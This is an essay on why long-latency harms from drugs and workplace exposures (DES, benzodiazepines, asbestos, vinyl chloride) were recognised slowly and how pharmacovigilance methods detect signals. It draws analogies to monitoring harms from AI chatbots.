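From about 1940, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A randomised trial in 1953 found that it did not work. According to *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter*, doctors overlooked the result because they were so sure that failing pregnancies lacked oestrogen.

Between 1966 and 1969 the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst saw young women with vaginal cancer at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, which had never recorded the disease in a woman under 50 before 1966. Their mothers told him they had taken diethylstilbestrol while pregnant. In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) compared eight patients with 32 women born in the same hospitals within five days of them. They interviewed all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages, and found that seven of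 the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol. The FDA told doctors that year to stop giving the drug to pregnant women, but European doctors continued until 1978.

The American warning came 31 years after DES was first prescribed. The study was published only five years after the first Boston patient, and much of the remaining time was latency, the years the cancer took to develop. *Clear cell adenocarcinoma and the current status of DES-exposed females* (1981) describes a registry of more than 400 patients, in which the cases linked to the drug occurred between ages 7 and 30 and peaked at about 19. Later research found cases at older ages, and *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) reports a small second peak at 42.

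The study could be so small because the tumour was rare. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* puts the risk to exposed daughters at about 40 times the usual level, which is still only one in 1,000. Following exposed families at a single hospital might therefore have missed the link. One Boston hospital had treated 675 women with the drug. If half of them had a daughter, doctors tracking those daughters would have had less than one chance in three of seeing a case.

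Researchers established other harms later, although these affected far more people. By age 45, 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of unexposed women. That is 180 additional women in every 1,000, whereas one in 1,000 developed the cancer. Eight patients were enough for researchers to link the drug to that rare cancer, but after half a century of studying thousands of women, they still disagree about whether it raises the risk of breast cancer, which is common. American studies in 2006 and 2011 found roughly double the risk after age 40, and a 2019 follow-up found that the increase had since lessened. *Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol* (Boekel and van Leeuwen, 2025) reports no increase among 12,249 exposed Dutch women.

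### Benzodiazepine dependence

Benzodiazepines, the class of sedatives that includes Valium, can cause withdrawal symptoms after only days or weeks of use. The first went on sale in 1960. *Long-term neurological consequences following benzodiazepine exposure* notes that within a year a clinical study had linked the drugs to dependence, but that doctors overlooked the early reports because benzodiazepines were much less likely to kill in an overdose than the older barbiturates.

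Officials were slow and inconsistent in recognising the harm. The FDA restricted the drugs in 1975, and a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on their dangers in 1979, but in 1980 a British government committee concluded that their potential for addiction was low. Citizen Network's *The Iatrogenic Tranquilliser Scandal* reproduces the committee's estimate that 28 people in the United Kingdom had become dependent between 1960 and 1977.

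The following year, according to *Pattern of benzodiazepine use in psychiatric outpatients in Pakistan*, Petursson and Lader showed conclusively that ordinary doses could produce a withdrawal syndrome. By 1988, guidelines advised doctors to prescribe the drugs for no more than two to four weeks. *Beyond Prescriptions Monitoring Programs* says this advice had little impact. In *Is there still a role for benzodiazepines in general practice?*, King counts just over 18 million prescriptions in 1990.

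One reason for the delay is that withdrawal symptoms resembled the illness being treated. *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine and Z-drug dose reduction* notes that withdrawal causes anxiety, panic and insomnia, so a doctor can mistake it for a relapse of the original condition. Restarting the tablets relieves the symptoms, which makes the diagnosis of relapse look correct.

The meaning of addiction caused further confusion. *Benzodiazepine dependence* (1983) found that euphoria and escalating doses were very rare, so anyone looking for those would have found few addicts. But it found "abundant evidence" of true dependence in a significant minority of patients on normal doses. Two features helped to distinguish their withdrawal from a relapse of anxiety. It commonly lasted only 5 to 15 days, and some of its symptoms, such as seizures and disturbed perception, were not symptoms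 of anxiety. Studies of chatbots and loneliness would similarly need a way to distinguish loneliness caused by chatbots from loneliness that users already had.

### What the medians leave out

The American warning on diethylstilbestrol came 31 years after the drug's launch, and the limit on benzodiazepine prescriptions came 28 years after the launch of those drugs. Although the delays were similar, the records needed to study the harms went back very different lengths of time. A researcher studying benzodiazepine withdrawal in 1975 could have used prescriptions from the same month. Herbst, studying diethylstilbestrol, needed to know about pregnancies that had ended some two decades earlier, and he was fortunate that the mothers remembered.

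Some studies measure the time to onset for each patient. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* (Sohn, 2026) describes an analysis of cancers reported in people taking drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. The median time to onset ranged from 0.83 to 1.67 years for the targeted synthetic drugs and from 3.58 to 7.08 years for the conventional ones. These figures come only from reported cases, so they are also subject to right truncation.

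All these studies miss harms that nobody has recognised. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system. The heavy reliance on case reports also favours harms that a doctor can notice in a single patient, such as liver failure in a healthy young adult, over diffuse ones. Studies that follow every approved drug have the same problem, because they count a drug whose harm nobody has noticed as having had no safety event. A cohort study that closed in 2002 would have counted benfluorex this way after 26 years on sale. Researchers have since attributed at least 1,300 deaths in France to the drug.

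## How long occupational diseases took to appear and be recognised

Diseases caused by dusts and gases at work can take decades longer to appear than most drug reactions. Inspectors' reports and medical papers show when people first suspected the cause, so historians can compare how long a disease took to appear in individual workers with how long governments took to act. The best-documented case is asbestos, a fibrous mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, cement sheets and brake linings. It causes mesothelioma, lung cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

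### Why asbestos latencies differ

van der Bij, Koffijberg and colleagues (2012), in *Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma*, studied 1,353 Dutch patients who applied for compensation between 2005 and 2008. The median time from first exposure to diagnosis was 49 years, with a range of 19 to 78, and for 44% of the patients it was at least 50 years. In South Korea, Huh and colleagues found a mean of only 33.7 years among 923 mesothelioma patients. The standard deviation was 13.8 years, and nine in ten patients fell between 14 and 58 years.

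The shorter latencies in the South Korean data may reflect when the data end rather than faster development of the disease. South Korean asbestos use did not peak until 1992 and the data end in 2021, so right truncation excludes any latency above 29 years for people first exposed in the peak year. A typical Dutch patient was first exposed in the late 1950s, which left time for much longer latencies to be recorded.

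Brims (2021), in *Epidemiology and Clinical Aspects of Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma*, reports that the average latency of mesothelioma in Western Australia's registry was 26 years for patients diagnosed from 1960 to 1979 and 52 years for those diagnosed from 2010 to 2019. Most exposure had happened in the same few decades, so the later patients came from the same ageing population as the earlier ones.

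Age produces another difference in latency that has little to do with biology. Huh and colleagues found that each year's delay in first exposure shortened latency by about a year, but their analysis held the patient's age constant, which makes the result close to simple subtraction. If two people fall ill at 70, and one started work at 20 and the other at 21, their latencies are 50 and 49 years.

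The evidence is mixed on whether heavier exposure makes mesothelioma appear sooner. Bianchi and Bianchi (2009), in *Malignant pleural mesothelioma in Italy*, found a mean latency of 35 years among insulation workers around Trieste, who handled asbestos directly, and 55 years among seafarers. But the comparison included only 11 insulation workers, and other studies have found no link between dose and latency.

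*Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea* (Kang et al., 2025) reports mean latencies of 45.3 and 46.3 years for two grades of asbestosis, across 1,110 cases. Yet British inspectors who examined asbestos workers for a 1930 report found that 66% of those with 20 or more years in the job already had the disease. The Korean figures run to the date of diagnosis, and many of the patients were identified through compensation claims, routine health checks and surveys of people living near old mines and factories, most of them after 2009. Asbestosis can progress slowly, so some patients had probably been ill for years by then. Mesothelioma usually kills within about a year of diagnosis and is much less likely to go unnoticed for so long.

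### The Peto model

Mesothelioma is so rare without asbestos that researchers can study how the risk grows with time almost undisturbed by other causes. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, used a study that followed 17,800 members of a North American insulation workers' union from 1967 to 1979. For men who had started work between 1922 and 1946, the annual death rate fitted a simple formula:

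death rate = b × t^k

Here t is the number of years since first exposure, and k was about 3.2. The constant b depends on the amount and type of asbestos, and was 4.37 × 10⁻⁸ for these men. The formula gives about 0.6 deaths a year per 1,000 men after 20 years, 2.3 after 30 and 5.8 after 40. Doubling the time multiplies the death rate by about nine, while doubling the dose roughly doubles it.

The delay runs from first exposure and includes any years after the worker leaves. If a man has two brief, equally heavy exposures, one at age 20 and one at 40, the first contributes about nine times as much to his risk at 60 as the second. The oldest records, those of his earliest employer, may therefore matter most.

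Age at first exposure to asbestos had little or no effect on the mesothelioma rate a given number of years later. It had a large effect on lifetime risk, because men first exposed at an older age usually die of something else first. Peto and colleagues estimated that about 15% of men who began insulation work at 20 would die of mesothelioma before 80, compared with less than 1% of men who began at 50. They modelled the rate as rising with a power of the time since first exposure. They cautioned that any exponent from 2.5 to 4 would fit the available studies, and preferred to say that it lay between 3 and 4.

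The model also helps to explain how dose affects recognition. Berry, Reid and colleagues (2012), in *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, followed almost 7,000 people who had worked at a blue-asbestos mine in Western Australia, most of them for less than a year. In the most heavily exposed group, mesothelioma of the lung lining reached an annual rate of 200 cases per 100,000 people after 21 years. In the least exposed group, this took 32 to 42 years. But the share of cases appearing within 25 years did not clearly differ between the groups (18% and 11%). Heavier exposure seems to have produced more cases at every stage without making each case appear much earlier. With heavier exposure, a local doctor would still have seen a suspicious number of patients a decade or more sooner.

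The formula works less well after several decades. Using the 84 deaths known by the end of 1986, researchers predicted 509 mesothelioma deaths among the male Wittenoom workers by 2008 if risk kept rising as a simple power of time. There were 302. The forecast was 297 when they assumed that the lungs clear 15% of the fibres each year. Berry and colleagues doubt that clearance fully explains the shortfall, because fibre counts from post-mortems suggest a rate of only 9% a year, and deaths since 2000 had exceeded the lower forecast.

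However, the risk does not seem to vanish. *Mesothelioma risk after 40 years since first exposure to asbestos* (2014) pooled data on 22,048 people in eight groups. The risk of mesothelioma of the lung lining rose more slowly from about 45 years after first exposure, but nobody lived long enough for the excess risk to disappear.

### The ten-year minimum

Compensation schemes and courts need a rule to decide whether asbestos could have caused a particular tumour. The Helsinki Criteria, a widely used set of expert guidelines, require at least ten years between first exposure and mesothelioma. This minimum is broadly consistent with the Peto formula, which gives only 0.07 deaths per 1,000 insulation workers in the tenth year and probably overstates the risk that early.

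Some mesotheliomas caused by asbestos may appear before the minimum latency has passed. Klebe and colleagues describe a man who spent three or four months on demolition work at 55 and was diagnosed with mesothelioma 8.5 years later. He had inherited mutations in two genes that help cells to repair damaged DNA or destroy themselves, which could have made the cancer develop faster. In the series they collected, the share of cases with a latency under ten years ranged from 0.1% (2 of 1,968 in Australia) to 3.9% (24 of 614 in Britain). Some of these patients may have forgotten an earlier exposure. A minimum latency is a sensible starting point for attribution, but applying it without exception would reject a few claims for cancers that asbestos probably caused.

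### A century of warnings

Latency accounts for only part of the time governments took to control asbestos. Gee and Greenberg trace the British history in *Asbestos*, a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies on hazards that authorities were slow to address.

| Year | Event | Years since the 1898 warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Factory inspector Lucy Deane reports that asbestos dust injures workers' lungs | 0 |
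| 1931 | Britain introduces dust controls and compensation for asbestosis | 33 |
| 1955 | Richard Doll publishes a tenfold lung cancer risk in long-serving workers | 57 |
| 1960 | A South African study links asbestos to mesothelioma | 62 |
| 1969 | Britain tightens its dust limits but does not take cancer into account | 71 |
| 1998 | Britain decides to ban all remaining asbestos | 100 |

Deane's warning came about two decades after large-scale mining began, roughly the time asbestosis would have taken to become common. The next 33 years of delay were due to a failure to follow up. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw an asbestos worker who said the other nine people in his workroom had all died at around 30. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked it or examined the surviving workers at the factory. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes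 of industrial disease.

Murray had also told the inquiry that employers were now taking more trouble over dust, so disease was less likely than before. Similar reassurances recurred for decades. Evidence of harm reflects conditions 20 or 40 years earlier, so a manufacturer can reply that conditions have since improved. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". Sometimes conditions have improved, but nobody can confirm it without waiting for another generation of workers. AI developers could give the same reply more easily, since the version suspected of causing harm may have been out of use for years.

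Healthy survivors also made asbestos seem safer than it was. As a union adviser visiting asbestos factories in the 1980s, Gee met workers who pointed to the pensioners at the annual party as proof that the dust was harmless. This evidence left out the people the dust had killed. The 1930 inspection had a milder form of this bias, because it examined only current employees and missed those who had left through illness.

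Once somebody investigated mesothelioma, its cause took less time to identify. In 1955 a South African doctor noticed an unusual number of these tumours around the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They toured the area, asked relatives and colleagues about the pasts of those who had died, and found asbestos exposure in 45 of 47 cases. They published in 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Britain fully banned asbestos 34 years later.

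Many people would still have died even if action on asbestos had been prompt. A projection that Gee and Greenberg reproduce puts the peak in British mesothelioma deaths some 50 to 60 years after the peak in asbestos imports. Earlier bans could still have prevented a large share of the deaths. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have meant 34,000 fewer victims, against an expected total of 52,600 for 1969 to 2030.

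### Vinyl chloride and engineered stone

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. Four men who worked with the gas at a B.F. Goodrich plant near Louisville, Kentucky, developed angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, in the liver. Doctors diagnosed the cases between September 1967 and December 1973, and the CDC, the US public health agency, reported them in *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974). The section where the men worked had about 270 employees.

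As with diethylstilbestrol, a few cases were enough because the tumour was rare. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, no more than 20 or 30 Americans developed it each year. At 25 cases a year in a population of about 210 million, the expected number in a group of 270 people over six years is roughly 0.0002. Including former employees would enlarge the group, but even with ten times as many people the expected number would be only 0.002.

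The workers were also in one place, so one doctor could see the pattern. In a 1997 commentary, CDC credited the plant's physician, John Creech, and a colleague, Maurice Johnson, with the first observation. Within a year of their report, American regulators set a much stricter exposure limit, which a federal court upheld.

Heath, Falk and Creech (1975), in *Characteristics of cases of angiosarcoma of the liver among vinyl chloride workers*, counted 13 American cases in four plants, at least 400 times the expected number. The average latency, from first work with the gas to diagnosis, was 20.3 years, and the earliest case dated from 1961. The Louisville section began production in 1938, 36 years before the 1974 report. Recognition was quicker, with the report coming a little over six years after the first Louisville diagnosis.

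Even that delay could have been shorter. Falk and Carter note that in 1971 an Italian group reported tumours in rats that had inhaled vinyl chloride, but that most people accepted it as a carcinogen only after the Louisville cases. Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, in *Vinyl chloride*, describe how companies had evidence of damage to workers' skin and bones, and to the livers of laboratory animals, but at first hid it from other workers and regulators. They say companies did the same with the later evidence of cancer.

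Silicosis from engineered stone became visible quickly. Manufacturers make this kitchen-worktop material by binding crushed quartz with resin, and it can contain more than 90% crystalline silica, about three times as much as typical granite. Cutting it dry produces dense clouds of fine dust. Ordinary silicosis usually appears after ten years or more of exposure, but some worktop cutters fell seriously ill within ten years of starting, often in their thirties or forties. Doctors already knew that silica scars the lungs, so they only had to identify a new source of it. Even so, the material had been on the market for decades before Australia banned it in 2024.

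### Rarity, clustering and who was looking

Lung cancer among asbestos workers shows how much a disease's background rate matters to when its cause is recognised. German authorities accepted the link in 1938, when lung cancer was still uncommon, and made the cancer a compensable industrial disease in 1943. Britain did not compensate it until about 30 years after Doll's 1955 study, and then only in workers who also had asbestosis. By that time smoking had made lung cancer common. Smoking alone multiplied the risk about tenfold and asbestos alone about fivefold, but together they multiplied it more than fiftyfold, so asbestos was contributing to many cancers that seemed to be caused by smoking. The rarity of lung cancer made the German decision easier, though it cannot explain the whole difference between the two countries.

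Whether cases appear clustered depends on where people look as well as on where the harm occurs. British research concentrated on asbestos factories, which had stable workforces and, after 1931, some dust control. The worst exposure was often among people who used the products, such as insulation workers, who moved between sites and employers. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later called the focus on factories a "stupid mistake". A London surgeon who had never worked in an asbestos trade died of mesothelioma at 47. He had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the hospital where he trained. People who use AI at home are similarly dispersed and have no company doctor in common.

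By 1918, more than a decade before Britain regulated asbestos dust, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they expected to have to pay for their illnesses. Manufacturers had reasons to discourage research into the harm. Directors of Turner Brothers, Britain's leading asbestos firm, tried to suppress Doll's findings, and a company refused to give the American physician Irving Selikoff its records, so he had to work from trade union lists. A company's own doctor can find a harm, as Creech did, but it was an exceptionally rare tumour that alerted him. For common illnesses, someone has to collect comparable figures for years before any pattern emerges, and Gee and Greenberg observe that such monitoring "rarely meets the short-term needs of anyone".

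## Signals: how a hidden harm is first detected

When a harm is so common that a few more cases don't stand out, investigators have to compare numbers to find an excess of cases. An excess that looks convincing enough to investigate is a signal.

The standard definition of a signal comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). In the version quoted in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025), a signal is information from one or more sources that suggests a new, possibly causal link between an intervention and an event, or a new aspect of a known link. The link must be likely enough "to justify verificatory action", and the event can be harmful or beneficial. *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* (Sartori, Aronson and Onakpoya, 2020)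 uses a longer version, which adds that the link would command the attention of regulators, doctors or society.

The definition doesn't require any particular kind of evidence, so a signal can be one doctor's report or a randomised trial. A statistical excess is only a "signal of disproportionate reporting" until someone has judged whether it deserves investigation. These judgements vary, and Sartori and colleagues note that independent assessors often disagree about whether a drug caused a reaction. For their own review, they counted as a signal whatever the original researchers had called one.

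### Disproportionality in voluntary reports

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions to national databases. These reports do not show how many people took each drug, so analysts cannot calculate a risk from them. Instead, they check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on all others. The following counts are from an invented database.

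| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product under study | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other products | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(12 ÷ 400) ÷ (200 ÷ 100,000) = 3% ÷ 0.2% = 15

The reporting odds ratio compares reports that name the event with those that do not, and for rare events it comes to nearly the same thing:

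(12 × 99,800) ÷ (388 × 200) = 15.4

*A multi-database pharmacovigilance study reveals distinctive immunosuppressive and opportunistic infection disproportionality signals* (Yu, Hou and Xu, 2026) applies a common rule for the first of these measures. The rule requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Here it is 148, so the product passes easily.

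Ratios based on very few reports are unstable. If 0.01 reports of an event are expected by chance and one arrives, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 100. Bayesian methods shrink such ratios towards 1, the value for no association, and shrink them less as reports accumulate. One Bayesian measure, the information component, adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts, divides the first by the second, and takes the logarithm of the result. Before the logarithm, the ratio for the single report falls from 100 to about 3 (1.5 ÷ 0.51). For the invented product, with 12 reports where 0.84 are expected, the ratio falls only from 14 to 9.

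Now suppose the same harm takes four years to appear. Ten of the twelve reporters do not suspect the product and send no report, which leaves two reports of the event among 390. The proportional reporting ratio falls to 2.6, which is still above 2, but there are too few reports and the chi-square statistic is only 1.9. An analyst following the rule would therefore not flag the product, even though it has harmed as many people. Relaxing the rule would not help much, because the 95% confidence interval for the reporting odds ratio runs from 0.6 to 10 and a large database contains many pairs of products and events with two reports.

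Under-reporting does not change the ratio if it affects all reports equally. If people submitted half as many reports of every kind, the counts would be 6 of 200 compared with 100 of 50,000, and the ratio would still be 15. Delay distorts the ratio more because it removes reports of one kind and leaves the rest.

Voluntary reporting systems miss most adverse drug reactions, even those without a long delay. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir collected studies that compared the reactions found by intensive monitoring with those that reached a reporting system. The median share unreported was 95% in five hospital studies of more serious reactions, and 85% in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin dies and peels away, is hard to overlook and usually begins within weeks of starting a drug.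 Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national reporting programme.

Analysts can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying every count by a fixed number, such as twenty, because its extent is unknown and may differ between drugs, as *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* points out. Under-reporting is probably worse for delayed harms. *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset* (Karimi, Star and colleagues, 2013) notes that people are less likely to report a reaction that begins after treatment has ended.

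Disproportionality works best for an event that is rare, distinctive and appears soon after exposure. In *Immune checkpoint inhibitors and myocarditis–myositis–myasthenia gravis overlap*, Pacaci, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) searched 15.2 million reports in the FDA's database for patients who simultaneously had heart inflammation, muscle inflammation and a disorder of the nerve signals to muscles. They found 151 cases, of which 131 involved immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. The reporting odds ratio was 397. Among the reports with usable dates, half of the patients had fallen ill within 25 days of starting treatment.

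High ratios can also be misleading. Hammad and colleagues describe an early analysis that found more reports than expected of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins for cholesterol. An FDA investigation and later population studies found no increased risk. A drug can also appear to cause the illness it treats, or a reaction caused by another drug the patient was taking.

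The opposite error, masking, could matter a good deal for AI. If another product is strongly linked to the event, its reports raise the rate that analysts use for comparison. If 2,000 of the other 100,000 reports were of the event, instead of 200, the invented product's ratio would fall from 15 to 1.5. Similarly, if most chatbots shared a harm and the database consisted largely of reports about chatbots, each would look normal beside the others.

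Hammad and colleagues report that the algorithms become less precise over a drug's life, as reports accumulate from more varied patients and publicity influences what people report. A harm that takes ten years to appear would therefore have to stand out when false leads are most common.

### Time-to-onset tests

Other methods look at when events happen after people start a product. An event that has nothing to do with a drug should occur at a roughly constant rate after the first dose, while one that the drug causes will often bunch together at some point. Sauzet and Cornelius (2022), in *Generalised weibull model-based approaches to detect non-constant hazard*, develop tests based on this idea. Analysts take everyone who started the drug, record the time to the event or to the end of observation, and fit a Weibull curve, whose hazard at time t is

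(α ÷ θ) × (t ÷ θ)^(α − 1)

Here θ is the scale and α the shape, and the hazard is constant only if α is 1. The analyst raises a signal if the 95% confidence interval for α excludes 1. The analyst doesn't need a control group, which would be useful for a technology that nearly everyone uses.

A simple Weibull hazard can rise or fall over time, but not both, so the basic test is poor at detecting a risk that peaks midway through the observation period. Sauzet and Cornelius try two remedies. The double test fits the curve once to the whole period and once to the first half, with a stricter significance level for each. The generalised test uses a more flexible curve with two shape parameters and raises a signal only if both differ from 1. They simulated groups of 2,500 to 10,000 patients and counted how often each test detected the reactions they had added. These are the results when there were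 about 50 such reactions.

| When the reactions occurred | Double test | Generalised test |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the observation period | 32% | 79% |
| Middle | 61% | 58% |
| Third quarter | 63% | 5% |

Both tests raised false signals about 5% of the time, so for late reactions the generalised test did no better than chance. Even with more than 200 late reactions, it detected only 14% of them. Sauzet and Cornelius recommend using the two tests together.

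"Late" here means late within the observation period the analyst chose. When the tests were applied to 19,817 British women taking bisphosphonates for brittle bones, that period was 15 days for headache, 90 days for muscle and joint pain, and a year for hair loss and carpal tunnel syndrome. Both tests detected the headaches and the pain, which the drugs are known to cause. They also flagged hair loss, which no published evidence had linked to the drugs. Osteonecrosis of the jaw, a well-known reaction in which part of the jawbone dies, usually after prolonged use, was left out because too few cases occurred within the observation period.

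A longer period would capture more slow cases but would weaken the assumption of a constant background rate. People who have used a product for twenty years are twenty years older than when they started, and many diseases become more common with age. A Weibull test could then find a rising hazard for a product that causes no harm. The test would also miss harms that are equally likely on any day of use, such as a crash caused by a drowsy driver.

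Researchers in this field can count a delay of a week as long. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* compared onset-time tests with disproportionality for long-latency reactions in Dutch reports, and it included any reaction with a median onset of seven days or more.

Voluntary reports make onset times harder to interpret because they include only people who had the event. As Yu and colleagues explain, the reports therefore contain no follow-up time for people who took the drug and stayed well. A Weibull curve fitted to such reports describes the spread of reported onset times but cannot show how a patient's risk changes over time.

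That spread can depend on a handful of late cases. Pacaci and colleagues had usable dates for 53 patients on checkpoint inhibitors, with onsets from 4 to 1,674 days after the first dose. The shape parameter was 0.65 for all 53 patients and 1.39 for the 49 whose onset came within 365 days, while the median barely changed, from 25 days to 24. Under the cut-offs that Yu and colleagues use, leaving out the four slowest cases changes the classification from a harm that clusters early to one that clusters late.

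This odd result comes from the form of the Weibull curve. The curve needs a steep start and a very long tail to cover most patients at three or four weeks and a few after more than a year, which means a shape parameter below 1. Without the late onsets, the rest form a hump, which needs a shape parameter above 1. Pacaci and colleagues made the cut deliberately, published both figures and treated them only as descriptions. If a company had deleted its records after a year, analysts would have only the second figure and could not tell how much it depended on the cut.

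### Repeated testing of accumulating records

Health records also cover people who took a drug and were not harmed. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* likens a voluntary report to "a glimpse through a keyhole" because it usually describes only the day of the reaction. With continuous records, analysts can count events among exposed people every week, compare the total with the number expected from the background rate, and raise an alarm once the excess is large enough.

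A single test at the 5% level has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm. If analysts repeat the test ten times, at even intervals, as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%, and if they never stop testing, it approaches certainty. A sequential test sets a higher threshold to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, cite evidence that sequential testing has made detection faster and more powerful in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American network of health records.

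Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out such a threshold for incoming reports instead of health records, but the allowance for repeated looks follows the same principle. They test whether a group accounts for a much larger share of the reports than of the exposed population. Suppose that people over 60 make up 10% of a product's users, and an analyst wants to know whether they send more than 20% of the complaints. At a 5% limit on false alarms, the number of complaints from this group must reach the following level after t complaints in total:

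0.2t + 0.5 × √(2.07 × t × ln((2 + log₂ t)² ÷ 0.05))

The first term is the expected count if the group's share is exactly 20%. The rest is a margin for chance, and the log₂ t inside it grows slowly to allow for repeated checking. After 100 complaints, the group must have sent 40 of them to reach the threshold, whereas a single test planned in advance would need only 28. After 1,000 complaints the threshold is 265, so the required share has fallen from 40% to 26.5%. Watching 29 groups at once raises the threshold after 100 complaints only from 40 to 44.

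Another version of the test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and keeps betting that the next complaint will come from the group, at odds that are fair if the group makes 20% of complaints. If its true share is 20% or less, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever turning the £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. The analyst can therefore raise an alarm once the gambler's money reaches £20, without deciding beforehand when to look.

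Dai and colleagues reran the tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how large a disparity it required. They would have raised the alarm between 22 February and 20 April 2021.

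This case was favourable because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, which tends to begin within days of a dose. They also needed to know the age and sex make-up of the vaccinated population, which they estimated from separate government figures. A group can also be over-represented because its members report harms more readily. Dai and colleagues show that if no group is more than 25% more likely than average to report a given harm, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports has at least 1.4 times the average risk. But the 25% limit is an assumption that reports alone cannot confirm.

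Repeated testing is less likely to detect a harm with a long latency, because the years before the harm appears dilute the excess. Suppose a large group of people start using a product on the same day. Without the product they would suffer 100 events a year, and from the fourth year it adds another 50 a year. After four years the analysts expect 400 events and find 450, an excess of two and a half standard deviations. That would be significant in a single test but might well fall short of a threshold that allows for four years of weekly tests. If they had counted only the fourth year, they would have found 150 events against an expected 100, an excess of five standard deviations. To do that they would have had to guess the latency and know when each person started.

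### Self-controlled series and lagged cohorts

In a self-controlled case series, analysts compare people with themselves at other times. They take only people who had the event, mark a risk window after each prescription, and compare the rate of events inside these windows with the rate outside them. Suppose 100 people each had an event at some point in two years, and each had one prescription with a 30-day window. If the drug had no effect, about four of the events would fall inside the windows. If ten do, the ratio of the two rates is

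(10 ÷ 30) ÷ (90 ÷ 700) = 2.6

Each person is compared with themselves, so sex, genes and other fixed differences between people cannot explain the result. Changes over time still can. For example, someone who takes an antibiotic is usually ill that week, and the illness could be the cause rather than the drug.

A delayed effect can make the method misleading as well as insensitive. If the drug causes 20 additional events about 200 days after the prescription, all of them count towards the comparison period. With four events inside the windows and 116 outside, the ratio is 0.8, so the drug appears to protect people. Widening the window would capture the delayed events but leave less time for comparison. A person who uses a chatbot every day has no unexposed time after the first day.

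Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, using British primary-care records that cover about a fifth of the population. They paired seven antibiotics with 30 possible outcomes. Product labels listed 104 of the pairs as known reactions, and another 58 served as controls because no drug of that class had the outcome on its label. The risk window was 30 days and each observation period lasted two years.

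In the records for 2017 and 2018, the method detected 57% of the known reactions and correctly cleared 77% of the controls, counting only the 72 pairs with enough data. Among all 129 pairs with at least one event both inside and outside the windows, it detected 31% of the known reactions, even though more than 150,000 patients had taken the drugs. Coste and colleagues then compared each drug with amoxicillin, another antibiotic, to allow for the effects of the infection. This raised the share of controls correctly cleared to 89% but lowered the share of known reactions detected to 18%.

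To see whether the method could give early warning, Coste and colleagues also ran it on records from 1997 and 1998. It detected 14 known reactions, five of which were not yet on the labels. That is encouraging, but two of the five were pneumonia and the skin infection cellulitis. The researchers warn that an antibiotic can seem to cause these infections because doctors prescribe it to people who are already developing them.

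The method was late to detect tendinitis in people taking ciprofloxacin. The drug's label already listed this reaction in the 1990s, but the analysis detected it only in the records from two decades later. Tendon problems from this drug often start within days or weeks, so long latency is unlikely to explain the delay. Coste and colleagues attribute such misses partly to a shortage of data. They had chosen drugs and outcomes that suited the design, so the method would probably do worse on slower harms. In an earlier study they cite, of three recently approved drugs and nine outcomes, the method found all the acute outcomes but missed some of the slower ones.

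Lagged cohort studies are better suited to slow harms. Researchers follow exposed and unexposed people for years and disregard what happens in the first part of the follow-up, because the exposure could not yet have caused it. In the example of a harm that begins in the fourth year, a three-year lag raises the measured relative risk from 1.1 to 1.5. A lag also makes researchers less likely to mistake an effect for a cause. If people take up a chatbot because they are already becoming isolated, much of that isolation should appear in the early period that the researchers leave out.

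The lag is hard to choose when nobody knows the latency. If the lag is too short, the dilution remains, and if it is too long, researchers discard real cases. They can follow Rothman's advice and try several values, though each additional value adds another chance of a false alarm. Above all, the study needs exposure records that last longer than the latency. It also needs people who have not used the product, and they may be scarce or unusual once most of a profession has adopted it.

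### Proposals for collecting reports about AI

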